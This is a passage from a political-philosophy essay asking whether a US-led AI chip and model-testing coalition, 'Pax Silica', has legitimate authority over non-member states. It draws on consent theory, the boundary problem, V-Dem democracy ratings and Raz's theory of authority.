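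The narrow rule is sensible because bargaining between unequal states nearly always involves some economic pressure. If that pressure voided treaties, any government that regretted a deal could claim it had been coerced. Weak states also rely on treaties to hold strong ones to their word. These are good reasons for courts to enforce a treaty that a state signed under economic pressure, but much weaker reasons to think that the coalition has gained a moral right to that state's obedience.

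Treaty law may not apply to much of what the coalition does. American export rules are domestic law, and the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed in November 2026, creates no treaty obligations. If ten governments together tighten their own export laws and an outsider can no longer buy chips, the outsider has no new duty and so no complaint under Article 34.

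### Joining freely and ending up worse off

A group of states can leave others worse off simply by cooperating without them, if this removes conditions that the others relied on. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power" and uses it to explain why states join arrangements they dislike, in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999) and at greater length in the book *Ruling the World* (2000).

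Suppose an outsider's position is worth 10 before the coalition forms, when it can buy chips from any seller and rent out computing power to any customer. Once the coalition forms, chips, customers and investment move inside it. The outsider's position is now worth 4 if it stays out and 7 if it joins, because members can get chips again but must follow rules that others wrote and give up their Chinese customers. Nobody threatens the outsider. Its ministers compare 7 with 4 and sign, and they may even lobby for admission. Yet the country is 3 points worse off than before, because the coalition removed, without asking, the option of staying at 10, which the country would have chosen.

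This works only if the founders can do without the outsider. If they needed it, they would have to offer at least 10. A country that makes something essential, as the Netherlands makes chipmaking machines, can hold out for that, but most countries make nothing comparable. The pressure to join also grows with membership, because each new member makes life outside a little worse for the rest. In a coalition that grew in stages, as Amodei proposes, the last countries to join would therefore have the least choice, and the rules would be hardest to change by the time they arrived.

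Gruber's own example is the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994. In Gruber's account, nobody bullied the Mexican and Canadian governments, but they joined an arrangement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked". The order of events partly fits this account. According to Brookings (2016), Washington first made a bilateral deal with Canada, which prompted Mexico to ask for one too. But Brookings also says Mexico wanted to lock in ambitious market reforms, which would be a reason to like the agreement. A signature does not show which motive was decisive. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits the book with new insight into why states join institutions but disputes its explanation of why institutions have grown in number and strength.

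The founding of the World Trade Organization, which the philosopher Thomas Christiano describes in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015), is a clearer case. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 worked by consensus, so every member had a veto. In the early 1990s, many developing countries did not want the new agreements on intellectual property and services that the United States and the European Community were proposing. The United States and the European Community left the 1947 agreement rather than bargain with the countries that could veto their proposals. They set up a new agreement that combined the old trade concessions with the new agreements in a single package, called the Single Undertaking. The other members had to accept the package or lose the gains of some forty years, and they accepted.

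Together the two economies produced about half of the world's output, so they were in a position to leave, though they had far less than half of its people. Christiano thinks that developing countries benefited but that most of the gains went to rich ones. He also quotes an analysis by Richard Steinberg, who cites economic models in which some developing countries lose outright, at least in the short run. Buchanan and Keohane call poor countries' consent "merely nominal". A formal veto had protected poor countries only as long as the strongest members wanted to keep the institution.

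### Better off than what?

Amodei could reply that the outsider would not have kept its 10 anyway. He forecasts that, without a coalition, the world is heading for a contest in which autocracies may gain a decisive and perhaps permanent advantage. Suppose that contest would leave the outsider with 3. Then even staying out of the coalition, at 4, is an improvement, and joining is a large one.

| What the outsider would otherwise have had | If it stays out (4) | If it joins (7) |
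|---|---|---|
| Its position before the coalition (10) | Loses 6 | Loses 3 |
| An unrestrained race (3) | Gains 1 | Gains 4 |

The coalition, its terms and the signature are the same in both rows. A robber gets agreement by making refusal worse than it would otherwise have been, whereas a shopkeeper gets it by adding an option. If the right baseline is 10, the coalition has acted more like the robber, because it got the signature by making refusal worse. If it is 3, the coalition has given the outsider two options that are both better than what would otherwise have happened, and joining looks like ordinary consent. The consent standard therefore can't be applied until someone settles the baseline, and it includes no method for doing so.

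It seems better to compare the outsider's position with what would have happened without the coalition than with the past, since nobody can promise that the past will continue. But this baseline is a forecast, and the outsider may not share it. Suppose the outsider thinks the race has probability *p* and otherwise expects to stay at 10. Its expected position without the coalition is 3*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 7*p*. Joining, at 7, is better than this only if *p* is above 3/7, about 43%. Staying out, at 4, is better only if *p* is above 6/7, about 86%. At even odds the expected position is 6.5, so a country that joined would gain half a point and one that refused would lose 2.5. As long as members do better than non-members, excusing what the coalition does to countries that refuse takes more confidence that the race would happen than showing that joining is worthwhile.

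It also matters that American companies and the American government would be among the main participants in the race. If the coalition's founders count a race they would run themselves as part of the baseline, they are treating their own restraint as a gift to everyone else. A factory owner who stops dumping waste in a river has not earned the obedience of the villages downstream. Amodei would say that American restraint alone would not stop China's government or its labs. To the extent that is true, the founders are not responsible for the low baseline and can fairly cite it.

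The race can justify only measures that help to prevent it or limit its damage. Joint testing of dangerous models might help. Denying chips to a country like Indonesia would help only if the chips were likely to reach a rival, and steering investment towards members would not help at all. The coalition could test models together without interfering with outsiders' trade, which might leave those countries at 9. If its members pushed that figure down to 4 to win more signatures, the signatures would be poor evidence of consent.

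Amodei may not intend this, since making the disadvantages of staying outside "clear" could simply mean telling countries what they would miss. If the coalition denied chips only to adversaries, a country that declined to join might keep most of its 10, and if it later joined, its signature would count as meaningful consent.

### Whose consent is it?

In treaty law a government's signature counts as the state's, whether or not the government was elected. Even a government that breached its own constitution by signing usually cannot get out of the treaty, because Article 46 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows this only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

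Morally, a government's own legitimacy ought to affect whether its consent counts. The argument for discounting China's refusal is that an illegitimate government has no legitimacy to pass on. That argument also applies to coalition members with unelected rulers, such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, so their signatures on the Pax Silica Declaration would give it no authority over the people who live there.

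Some would still require every government's consent, to stop strong states from exploiting weak ones. A dictator who refuses to sell his country's minerals cheaply, for example, may be protecting people he has never consulted. When Buchanan and Keohane object that this requirement gives tyrannies a veto, they assume that an institution is legitimate either for everyone or for no one. Simmons finds the same assumption in Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau, in whose theories a single citizen's refusal to consent threatened to make the whole government illegitimate. The obvious solution was "partial legitimacy", or legitimacy with respect to only some citizens, but as far as Simmons knows, none of them adopted it.

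A coalition could make its rules binding only on the states that agree to them, so a tyrant could not block them for everyone else by refusing. But then the rules would not bind any state that refused, even a democracy like Brazil, and outsiders are the people the coalition most needs to show it has a right to rule.

Elected governments represent their people better, though still imperfectly. Voters choose a president, who appoints ministers, who send officials to a working group, which agrees on a definition of sensitive technology. Buchanan and Keohane observe that in a long enough chain, popular control becomes only nominal. A voter in Manila has consented to the Philippines' part in Pax Silica only in a very stretched sense.

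### Rules that change after the signature

A state that agrees to the coalition's rules in 2027 may find different ones in force two years later. Under Article 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. A coalition on AI probably would provide otherwise, since it could hardly wait for every member to agree each time the technology advanced. Amodei expects the rules to change. He models his testing regime on aircraft safety, but says that much more aggressive measures may be necessary if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". A state's consent to the testing regime would not amount to consent to those measures.

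Simmons distinguishes promising from consenting. A promise creates an obligation for whoever makes it, and if a state promises to follow a particular list of rules, that promise does not bind it to rules added later. Consent in the strict sense gives another party a right to act. A state could therefore authorise the coalition to set safety thresholds, and would then have agreed in advance to thresholds it had not seen. Simmons also insists that people can consent only intentionally and knowingly, so the authorisation would have to be clear about what power the state was handing over.

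Christiano similarly allows experts to write rules without the states' consent to each one, if some constraint keeps the experts to the aims that the states agreed on. An expert body could lower the compute threshold for testing because smaller models had become dangerous, but it could not use the same power to keep a safe Chinese competitor out of the market.

The remaining safeguard is the right to leave, which the law limits. If a treaty has no clause on withdrawal, Article 56 lets a state leave only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Christiano says that states can leave treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons only for a very good reason.

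Even a generous exit clause may be worth little after a few years. Suppose the outsider from the earlier example joined when membership was worth 7 to it. Since then its hospitals and ministries have come to depend on the coalition's models, and its Chinese suppliers have gone elsewhere. The coalition now changes its rules, and membership is worth only 5. Leaving would put the country at 2, below the 4 it would have had if it had never joined, because it would have to rebuild everything. So it stays, and the coalition can cite its membership as continued consent. Asking members to reaffirm the treaty every few years, as Buchanan and Keohane suggest, would not entirely solve this, because a country in that position would reaffirm.

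### How free does an agreement have to be?

Few agreements between states are perfectly free, so requiring perfect freedom would rule out nearly all of them. Simmons admits that the line between voluntary and involuntary consent is very fuzzy, with clear cases only at either end, such as consent given under a direct threat of serious violence.

Simmons also warns against defining involuntary consent too broadly. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that unjust institutions are a kind of extortion, so consent to them does not bind. Simmons replies that an institution's injustice to others need not make someone's agreement to it less free. A promise to a villain can bind, unless it is a promise to help with the villainy. On this view, an outsider that had signed on to the coalition's rules could not escape them merely by showing that the coalition was unjust. It would have to show that its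 choice was not free, or that its duty to oppose the injustice outweighed its obligation.

A choice can be unfree even without violence. Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, considered whether states could reform themselves so that their citizens really did consent. Klosko rejects the simplest scheme, telling people to consent or leave the country, as coercive. Outsiders have an easier choice in one way, since they can refuse the coalition without leaving home. But their choice is harder in another way, because an emigrant can pick among many countries, while an outsider that needs advanced chips can turn only to China's suppliers, which have few to spare.

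Christiano defends state consent but thinks it has to meet a higher standard than treaty law sets. The main argument for state consent is that states are still by far the best means of making large-scale power accountable to ordinary people. International bodies are accountable to people only through states, so people can have a say in international rules only if their states can agree or refuse. In a reply to critics, Christiano still treats state consent as necessary but looks for ways to modify it. Another argument is that nobody knows the best way to solve most global problems, and the freedom to stay out lets groups of states try different solutions. This seems particularly true of AI, where it is still unclear whether testing, licensing or legal liability would work best.

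However, an agreement made without force or fraud can still involve what Christiano calls "the most appalling unfair advantage taking". His example is a drowning swimmer who agrees to pay a very high price to a rescuer who could help easily. The swimmer's baseline is death, so agreeing to any price is a gain, but the agreement creates little obligation to pay, and courts often refuse to enforce contracts like it. Amodei's argument faces the same problem even if he is right about the race. Winning the argument about the baseline would show that the coalition had not coerced an outsider, but its terms could still be so exploitative that they bound the outsider only weakly.

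Fair terms are hard to get through voluntary negotiation. Christiano argues that a people's power over a decision should match how much it has at stake. In negotiation, those with the least at stake tend to have the most power, because they can most easily walk away. Wealth adds to the imbalance. Rich countries sent large teams of experts to the trade talks, while some poor ones could barely afford a single delegate. The poor countries did not know how weak the promised limits on farm subsidies were, and rich countries used small side payments to draw them out of their alliances one by one. The United States' separate AI-era trade deals with Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia might look similar, although those governments may well have preferred to deal separately. Sharing information, negotiating in one forum and bargaining as a group would help, but Christiano concedes that these measures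 only partly correct the imbalance.

The right to refuse also has a limit, which gives the coalition its best argument from within consent theory. Christiano holds that every state has a duty to cooperate on certain aims, among them international security and the avoidance of environmental catastrophe. A state that rejects a treaty serving such an aim must give an adequate explanation, for instance that the treaty would not work or would impose severely unfair burdens. It may not defy the vast majority of scientific opinion, free-ride on other countries' efforts, or hold out for a different scheme and so wreck one that would help everyone. If it has no adequate explanation, other states may pressure it and in some cases coerce it.

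AI is not on this list, but preventing an engineered epidemic would plausibly count as international security. A state that attracted business by hosting untested frontier models, while relying on other countries' safeguards, would be free riding. The coalition could then justifiably put that state at a disadvantage for staying outside.

This permission would cover rules on dangerous models, but not preferential trade within the coalition or a shared system of drug approval. It also assumes that representative states have negotiated the arrangement fairly. Brazil might say that it would accept tests by a body it had a seat on, but not tests on terms that Washington had set. That is a disagreement about method, on a subject where experts differ far more than they do about the climate. Someone would have to judge whether Brazil's explanation was adequate. If the coalition answered only to its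 members, the judges would be the governments whose terms Brazil had refused.

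## Who must have a say in the rules?

People often accept laws they voted against because they had a fair chance to defeat them. On the input standard, the coalition's rules could likewise bind a country that never agreed to them, if it had a fair say in making them. But a vote can't settle who should have a say, because people would first have to agree on who can vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem and have proposed two main solutions.

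### Affected or subjected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin defends this view in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argues that shared territory or nationality, the usual basis for deciding who votes together, matters only because people who live together tend to affect one another's interests. It becomes a poor guide to who should vote when a decision has large effects across a border.

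Under the all-subjected principle, only those whom a rule binds are entitled to a say in it. Abizadeh applies a version of this principle to borders, arguing that a state owes a justification to everyone it coerces. Sofia Näsström's *The Challenge of the All-Affected Principle* (2011) also bases the claim to a say on being subject to laws rather than merely affected by them. On this view, being harmed and being ruled are different complaints. A new bakery may ruin the one across the street without governing it. An official who orders the old bakery to close exercises power over its owner, even if the order barely affects her because she was about to retire.

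The principles often disagree about the outsiders described earlier: rivals, non-aligned states and the states nobody asked.

| Outsiders | If everyone affected has a claim | If only those subjected have a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals, mainly China | Strong on chip controls, whose purpose is to hold them back | Weak on refusals to sell, which bind the exporter; stronger where US law binds a company that already holds the chips |
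| Non-aligned states, such as Malaysia | Strong on chips, trade and access to models | Strong on rules that follow chips into their data centres |
| States nobody asked | Moderate on prices and access; strong on testing for risks such as engineered epidemics | Almost none until they host data centres that the rules cover |

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This is awkward for the coalition because it gives its rivals a strong claim to a say in its rules. The principle applies to people, so Chinese patients and students have a claim even if it seems absurd to let Beijing vote on controls meant to restrain it. Their interests differ from their government's, and they have no elected government to speak for them. At the least, they could claim that coalition members should count the harm to them when deciding how far the controls should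 go. They could also have a right to be heard without having a vote, as a defendant does at trial.

The choice of principle matters even more for states that were not consulted. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts published by the China-based World Internet Conference, argues that AI's risks cross borders and no country can remain unaffected. If that is right, a farmer in Malawi has an interest in whether the coalition tests models for their usefulness in making pathogens. But the coalition gives her no orders, so she has no claim to a say under the all-subjected principle.

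### A vote on everything?

The usual objection to the all-affected principle is that it gives everyone a vote on everything, and Goodin agrees that it does. We cannot know whom a decision will affect until we know what the decision will be, and that depends on who votes. The testing rules might require laboratories in Nairobi if Kenyans helped to write them, and ignore Kenya otherwise. Goodin concludes that a consistent version of the principle must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would be nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question.

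Critics take this as proof that the principle is wrong. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines four men who propose marriage to one woman. Her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Some decisions belong to one person, even when they affect others.

Nozick's example of a woman choosing among suitors shows that being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a vote on it. The example supports the coalition only where the decision, like the woman's, is the coalition's own to make. Refusing to sell chips might qualify, if the seller has the right to withhold them. Threatening Malaysia with import restrictions for tolerating evasion of an American rule does not, because Washington has no right to decide Malaysia's laws.

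Goodin's circularity is also less of a problem here than in general, because the coalition's founders have announced whom they mean to affect. We can tell without predicting the result of a vote that a chip control on China will affect people in China, and that a rule on remote access will affect data centres in Johor.

Another reply is that having a say need not mean having an equal vote. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. An Indonesian would then have almost no say on American income tax, but a substantial say on whether Indonesian companies can rent out computing power. A state's say would also vary by decision, so it could have a seat on the body that sets testing thresholds without gaining one on mutual defence. This removes most of the absurdity, but someone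 has to measure the stakes, and rich states tend to measure them in money, as they did when they designed weighted voting at the International Monetary Fund.

Theorists often turn to the all-subjected principle because it looks more manageable. But Goodin replied in *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide* (2016) that it extends almost as far, because states claim authority over people far outside their borders. The November rule on remote access, for example, could subject a group with no fixed limit. The coalition could still shrink this group by claiming less authority. If it stopped regulating chips after their first sale, foreign operators would no longer be subject to its orders and would lose their claim to a say.

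However, if only subjection to a coalition's rules entitled outsiders to a say, its members could avoid all accountability to them by denying them access instead of regulating them. The coalition would owe a say to a foreign data centre that it asked to file a form, but not to a country that it cut off from every medical model.

It seems most reasonable to use both principles for different purposes. People who must obey the coalition's rules have a claim to share in making them, either directly or through a government that can reject them. People who are seriously affected by the coalition but don't have to obey it have a weaker claim, which is to be heard and given an answer.

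### A fair process without a vote

A hearing and an answer are part of what Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist who studies the European Union, calls *throughput* legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output, when officials turn demands into decisions. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) judges that process by its effectiveness, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Schmidt adds government *with* the people to Lincoln's government by and for the people.

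A coalition could give outsiders a say in its rules without a world parliament. If members planned to lower the compute threshold above which a model needs testing, they could publish the draft and their evidence months in advance, take comments from any government or company, reply in writing, and let an independent panel hear complaints. A Brazilian start-up couldn't vote down the new threshold, but it could show that the threshold would catch harmless translation models, and officials who went ahead anyway would have to explain why.

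Schmidt doubts that this can replace votes. In her account, good results and popular control can each make up for some lack of the other, but a better process makes up for neither, and a bad one damages both. On that view, a coalition with excellent procedures would still lack input legitimacy if outsiders had no vote.

For the coalition this is a little too strict. When officials have overlooked something, such as the translation models, a good consultation can serve as well as a vote, since both would lead to a better rule. It does much less when interests conflict. Washington wants Chinese customers out of Malaysian data centres, and some Malaysian operators want to keep them. Consultation would help officials understand the operators' losses but give them no reason to put those losses ahead of American security. Throughput can therefore partly replace votes, mainly where people disagree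 about facts.

Consultation also favors those already equipped to take part. Answering a technical draft takes engineers, lawyers and time. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Okolo and Raji report that about 13 of the African Union's 55 members had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, and that 27% of people in low-income countries had internet access. Most responses to a formally open consultation would come from Google, Nvidia and the governments of rich countries, unless the coalition paid for others to take part.

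Taking part in a forum also does not guarantee a say in its decisions. AI governance has many "multi-stakeholder" forums, in which companies, researchers and campaigners sit with governments. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that governments still make the decisions in these forums, from setting the agenda to carrying out commitments.

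Setting the agenda matters especially, because comments can only address what is in the draft. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, includes environmental harm among its main categories of risk, citing electronic waste and data centres' threat to water supplies. It also covers unemployment and the loss of African knowledge and cultural identity. None of these is among the four risks that Amodei's mandatory tests would cover. An African government invited to comment on those tests could argue about the thresholds, but it would need a part in setting the agenda to have water supplies added to the risks tested.

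### Who takes part now

The best-known figures on participation come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an expert body that advised the UN Secretary-General. It covered seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. Of the UN's 193 members, seven were parties to all of these initiatives, 68 to some, and 118, mostly in the Global South, to none.

The figure of seven is not very striking, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7 countries could have been parties to all of them. The figure of 118 is more informative, though it partly reflects who was invited, because most countries cannot simply join the G7 or the G20. The experts also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which nearly every state had supported. If they had included these, hardly any country would have been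 a party to none of the initiatives. The 118 countries lacked a place in the groups that the leading AI powers had formed for themselves.

Participation has widened since then. India and the African Union helped shape the outcome of the 2025 Paris summit, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. But the agency still counted more than 100 countries without a meaningful voice. On 6 and 7 July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027.

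Measured by attendance, the number of states left out of every forum has fallen from 118 to zero. But the Dialogue makes no binding rules. The US government sets the controls on chips, and the working groups that will define sensitive technologies belong to the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration. States have gained seats mainly where governments discuss AI, and much less where they decide who may have it.

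Pax Silica covers a small minority of states and a larger minority of people. The shares below are calculated from its membership and the UN's population estimates for 2025. They count the 23 states listed earlier, plus Paraguay and Portugal, which signed on 26 June 2026.

| Who counts as taking part | States | Share of UN members | Share of world population | The same without India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
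| The ten San Francisco signatories | 10 | 5% | 26% | 8% |
| States that had signed the Pax Silica Declaration by the end of June 2026 | 25 | 13% | 30% | 12% |
| Those 25 plus all other EU members | 46 | 24% | 34% | 16% |

India alone has almost three-fifths of the people in the 25 states, so whether Pax Silica looks broad or narrow depends largely on India's signature. Even on the most generous count, about two-thirds of humanity lives in countries that have not signed. These population shares also overstate how much say people have, because they count everyone in a signatory state as a participant, including people whose governments never consulted them.

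### Does democracy at home give a right to rule abroad?

A supporter could reply that the character of the members matters more than their number. Amodei wants democracies to lead, and American foreign policy experts debated a similar idea between 2006 and 2008. The UN Security Council had split over the invasion of Iraq and failed to stop mass killing in Darfur, so some experts looked for another body that could act.

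G. John Ikenberry and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed a Concert of Democracies in *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (2006), the final report of a Princeton project on national security. Members would commit to holding regular free elections, guaranteeing rights that independent courts could enforce, and not using force against one another. If the UN could not be reformed, the Concert could authorise force by a supermajority vote. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay, in *Democracies of the World, Unite* (2007), thought that about sixty countries would qualify, and also wanted members to trade more freely with one another. John McCain took up the idea in his 2008 presidential campaign as a League of Democracies.

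Supporters of a league of democracies argued that a body in which dictatorships vote has no better claim to speak for humanity than one made up of governments that answer to their people. In *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (2008), Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment replied that democracies should cooperate but that a formal league would fail. He argued that democracies had no common foreign policy, since several had opposed the Iraq war and large ones in the developing world, such as India and South Africa, guarded their sovereignty closely. He also expected much of the world to see the league as a way for Washington to bypass the UN, and pointed out that the United States needed undemocratic governments, including China's, for many of its aims.

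Much of this applies to AI. India is in Pax Silica, but Brazil and South Africa are not, and their commitment to elections has not led them to share Washington's view of chips. China is also one of the countries whose cooperation on dangerous models would matter most. The comparison has limits, because the Concert's defining power was to authorise war, and countries can much more easily share testing standards without agreeing on anything else.

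A democratic government has a right to rule its citizens largely because they choose it and can remove it. Foreigners can do neither. A fairly elected council in one town has no authority over the next town. So the usual basis for democratic authority gives the coalition a right to rule its members' own people, but not anyone else.

A defender needs a different argument, that democracies make better decisions. Buchanan and Keohane make it in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, which concerns military action to stop atrocities. Stable liberal democracies have a relatively strong commitment to human rights, and their free press, activists and courts expose bad reasoning. But this argument depends on how well democracies actually decide, and Buchanan and Keohane note that democratic institutions make leaders answer to "their own fellow citizens, not to foreigners". Voters rarely punish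 their governments for harming foreigners, so leaders may underrate the harm their decisions do to outsiders, or pursue strategic interests while claiming humanitarian motives.

If an export control costs Nvidia sales, the company can lobby Congress, and its employees and shareholders can vote. A Malaysian data centre that loses its largest customer because of the same control has no such influence. Voters sometimes care about foreigners, as campaigns against landmines and for debt relief showed. But such campaigns need vivid suffering and years of effort, and a licensing rule seldom leads to either.

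Buchanan and Keohane describe a version of the coalition designed to correct this. It could act only after it had warned the Security Council and the Council had failed to act. Before intervening, members would have to discuss every option, including peaceful ones, let doubting states question those in favour, and promise an independent body free access to the country after the intervention. That body would publish its findings on what the intervention had done and whether the original case for it had been credible.

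The same design would fit AI rules reasonably well. Before restricting a country's access to compute, members would hear from its government and from any member that doubted the evidence. Afterwards, an independent body would check whether chips had been leaking to a rival and how the restriction had affected local hospitals and universities. Officials would then have a reason to take harm to foreigners seriously, since someone would be measuring it. Access to evidence would be difficult, because much of the case for a restriction would come from intelligence agencies.

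Buchanan and Keohane advise against even the improved coalition they designed. Accountability would do little to win over the states left out. China had already reacted very badly to the idea of a democratic coalition for intervention. Excluded powers might refuse to cooperate, form their own alliances, and become harder to work with on trade or the climate. Buchanan and Keohane judge that somewhat better decisions would not be worth that risk.

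They prefer agreements in which a fragile democracy authorises partners of its choice, in advance, to protect it from violent overthrow, and can withdraw the permission at any time. For AI, a government might similarly invite coalition inspectors into its data centres and keep the right to cancel their access. That would respect the people subject to the rule, but a government that wanted to hide something could refuse the inspectors or send them away.

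The warning about a backlash is not decisive, because China has already launched a rival body and Amodei would say that the hostility comes from the competition itself. But the warning is a reason not to advertise the coalition as a club of democracies, if that label provokes rivals without giving members any authority over them.

### How democratic are the members?

The argument from better decisions also assumes that the members are democracies. A coalition would have to decide which countries qualify, and applicants would dispute the decision. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a Chinese digest of an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, calls this boundary the biggest weakness of Amodei's plan and gives Türkiye and India as uncertain cases.

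One widely used answer comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Gothenburg that combines the judgements of more than 4,200 experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) sorts countries into four types as of the end of 2025. A liberal democracy has free elections, plus courts and a legislature that restrain the government. An electoral democracy has free elections but weaker restraints. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections without enough freedom to make them fair, and a closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive.

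| V-Dem's rating | Pax Silica states by the end of June 2026 | Share of the 25 states' population |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Australia, Chile, Costa Rica, Finland, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Sweden | 14% |
| Electoral democracy | Argentina, Greece, Israel, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal, United Kingdom, United States | 20% |
| Electoral autocracy | El Salvador, India, Kazakhstan, Philippines, Singapore | 65% |
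| Closed autocracy | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 1% |

Seven of the 25 states are autocracies on this measure, and they hold about two-thirds of the 25 states' total population. Four of the ten San Francisco signatories are autocracies: India, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. By V-Dem's definitions, Türkiye and India are electoral autocracies, so a strict version of Amodei's coalition would exclude them.

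The United States is a harder case. V-Dem moved it from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, the first time in over 50 years it had been outside the top group. Its score on the liberal democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.57. American elections held up, and the decline came mostly from weaker media freedom and Congress failing to hold the president to account, along with some loss of judicial independence. Nord and colleagues report that their measure of legislative limits on the executive fell by a third in a year, to its lowest point in over a century.

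The argument that democracies make better decisions depends most on checks on the executive. The executive runs export controls, and outsiders gain from American democracy mainly when Congress, the courts or the press challenge it. If those checks weaken, a coalition led from Washington offers outsiders less protection, even if Americans still vote freely.

Several outsiders now score at least as well as the United States, which would lead them. Brazil scores 0.70, South Africa 0.63 and Ghana 0.61. Brazil's lead exceeds the margins of error, but South Africa's and Ghana's do not. Indonesia fell just below the line between democracy and autocracy in 2025, close enough that V-Dem treats its rating as uncertain. Of the 87 countries V-Dem counts as democracies, 49 are neither Pax Silica signatories nor EU members.

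Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators urge caution about such categories. In a commentary printed with the report, they call the cut-off points arbitrary, because countries on either side of a line may be very similar. They also think the report overstates the global decline. The ratings of India and the Philippines are open to dispute, since voters there do remove governments. But the four investigators stand behind the data, and they call the American decline the largest in a single year in the country's history. Measurement error alone would not move any of the 25 states across the line between democracy and autocracy.

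The coalition therefore has to choose between covering more people and admitting only democracies. If Pax Silica included only its 18 states that V-Dem rates as democracies, it would cover about 10% of the world's people instead of 30%. Even with every democracy in the world, it would cover only 26%, by V-Dem's count.

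## Can good results justify rules outsiders did not make?

A ship's captain in the Panama Canal has to hand control to a pilot they did not choose. The arrangement still seems legitimate because the pilot knows the channel and the captain wants to reach the other end. Under the output standard, the coalition might likewise legitimately bind countries that did not join it or help write its rules, provided it served them well. But providing a benefit does not always give someone the right to be obeyed.

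### Doing better by obeying

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built a theory of authority on this idea of service. *The Problem of Authority*, his 2006 restatement of the theory, sets two conditions. First, following the authority's orders must lead people to act better on the reasons they already have than they would otherwise. A captain already has reason to avoid the sandbanks, and obeying the pilot is the surest way to do it. Second, the matter must be one on which acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. Government psychologists might pick better friends for a man than he would, but he should still choose his own, so they have no authority over him.

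On Raz's account, a legitimate order replaces the reasons behind it. The captain does not weigh the pilot's order against their own guess about the water's depth, because doing so every time would waste the pilot's knowledge. Critics think it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz answers that people should override an authority only when it is clearly wrong. A captain could therefore disobey a pilot who was steering at another ship.

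An authority of this sort has power only over those who do better by following it, and only on matters where they do. The coalition might have authority over Malawi on which models are safe to release, but less over Britain, which has its own institute for testing them. It might have no authority over either country on who may rent out data centres.

### Applying the test to states

John Tasioulas applied Raz's test to international law in *The Legitimacy of International Law* (2010). On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* explains, the rules on the use of force could be legitimate even if trade rules were not, and the same rules could bind some states but not others. The test therefore does not guarantee outsiders equal treatment. The United States might claim an exemption from the rules on force because its power lets it promote justice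 in ways that other states cannot, and a poor country might claim one from environmental rules that burden it too heavily.

Samantha Besson puts more weight on coordination, because some questions need one shared answer even when people disagree about which is best. In *The Authority of International Law* (2009), she holds that consent can help states coordinate but is not necessary for it. She also makes legitimacy depend on a democratic process that respects the equality of states, according to the summary in the Anthology of Swiss Legal Culture's *Theorizing the Sources of International Law*. Testing frontier AI may well need a common standard, since a model banned in one country can still do damage from another, but that is not a reason for Washington to write the standard.

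*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) argues that international rules can be legitimate without either consent or democracy. National politicians answer to their own voters, so even a quite flawed international rule can treat foreigners more justly than those politicians would. For example, a Brazilian minister deciding whether to let a company release an untested AI model may give little thought to the people in Senegal who might die in an epidemic engineered with its help. If the coalition's rule corrected that bias, Brazil would have a duty to the Senegalese, rather than to the coalition, to follow it.

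But American officials have the same bias. Lefkowitz therefore asks for evidence that an institution is making a good-faith effort to find out what justice requires, and thinks that meeting Buchanan and Keohane's complex standard would provide it. A coalition that kept its reasons secret, or applied its rules more leniently to its members' companies, could not rely on this argument.

Scherz also argues, in *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, that an institution can gain authority over a state only on the basis of what that state owes its own citizens and people elsewhere, not on the basis of the state's own good. This limit seems right. Under it, the coalition could claim authority to stop a country from hosting a model that might cause an epidemic abroad, but it could not claim any over a country that merely chose a slower or less profitable way to use AI.

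### Obedience without a right to it

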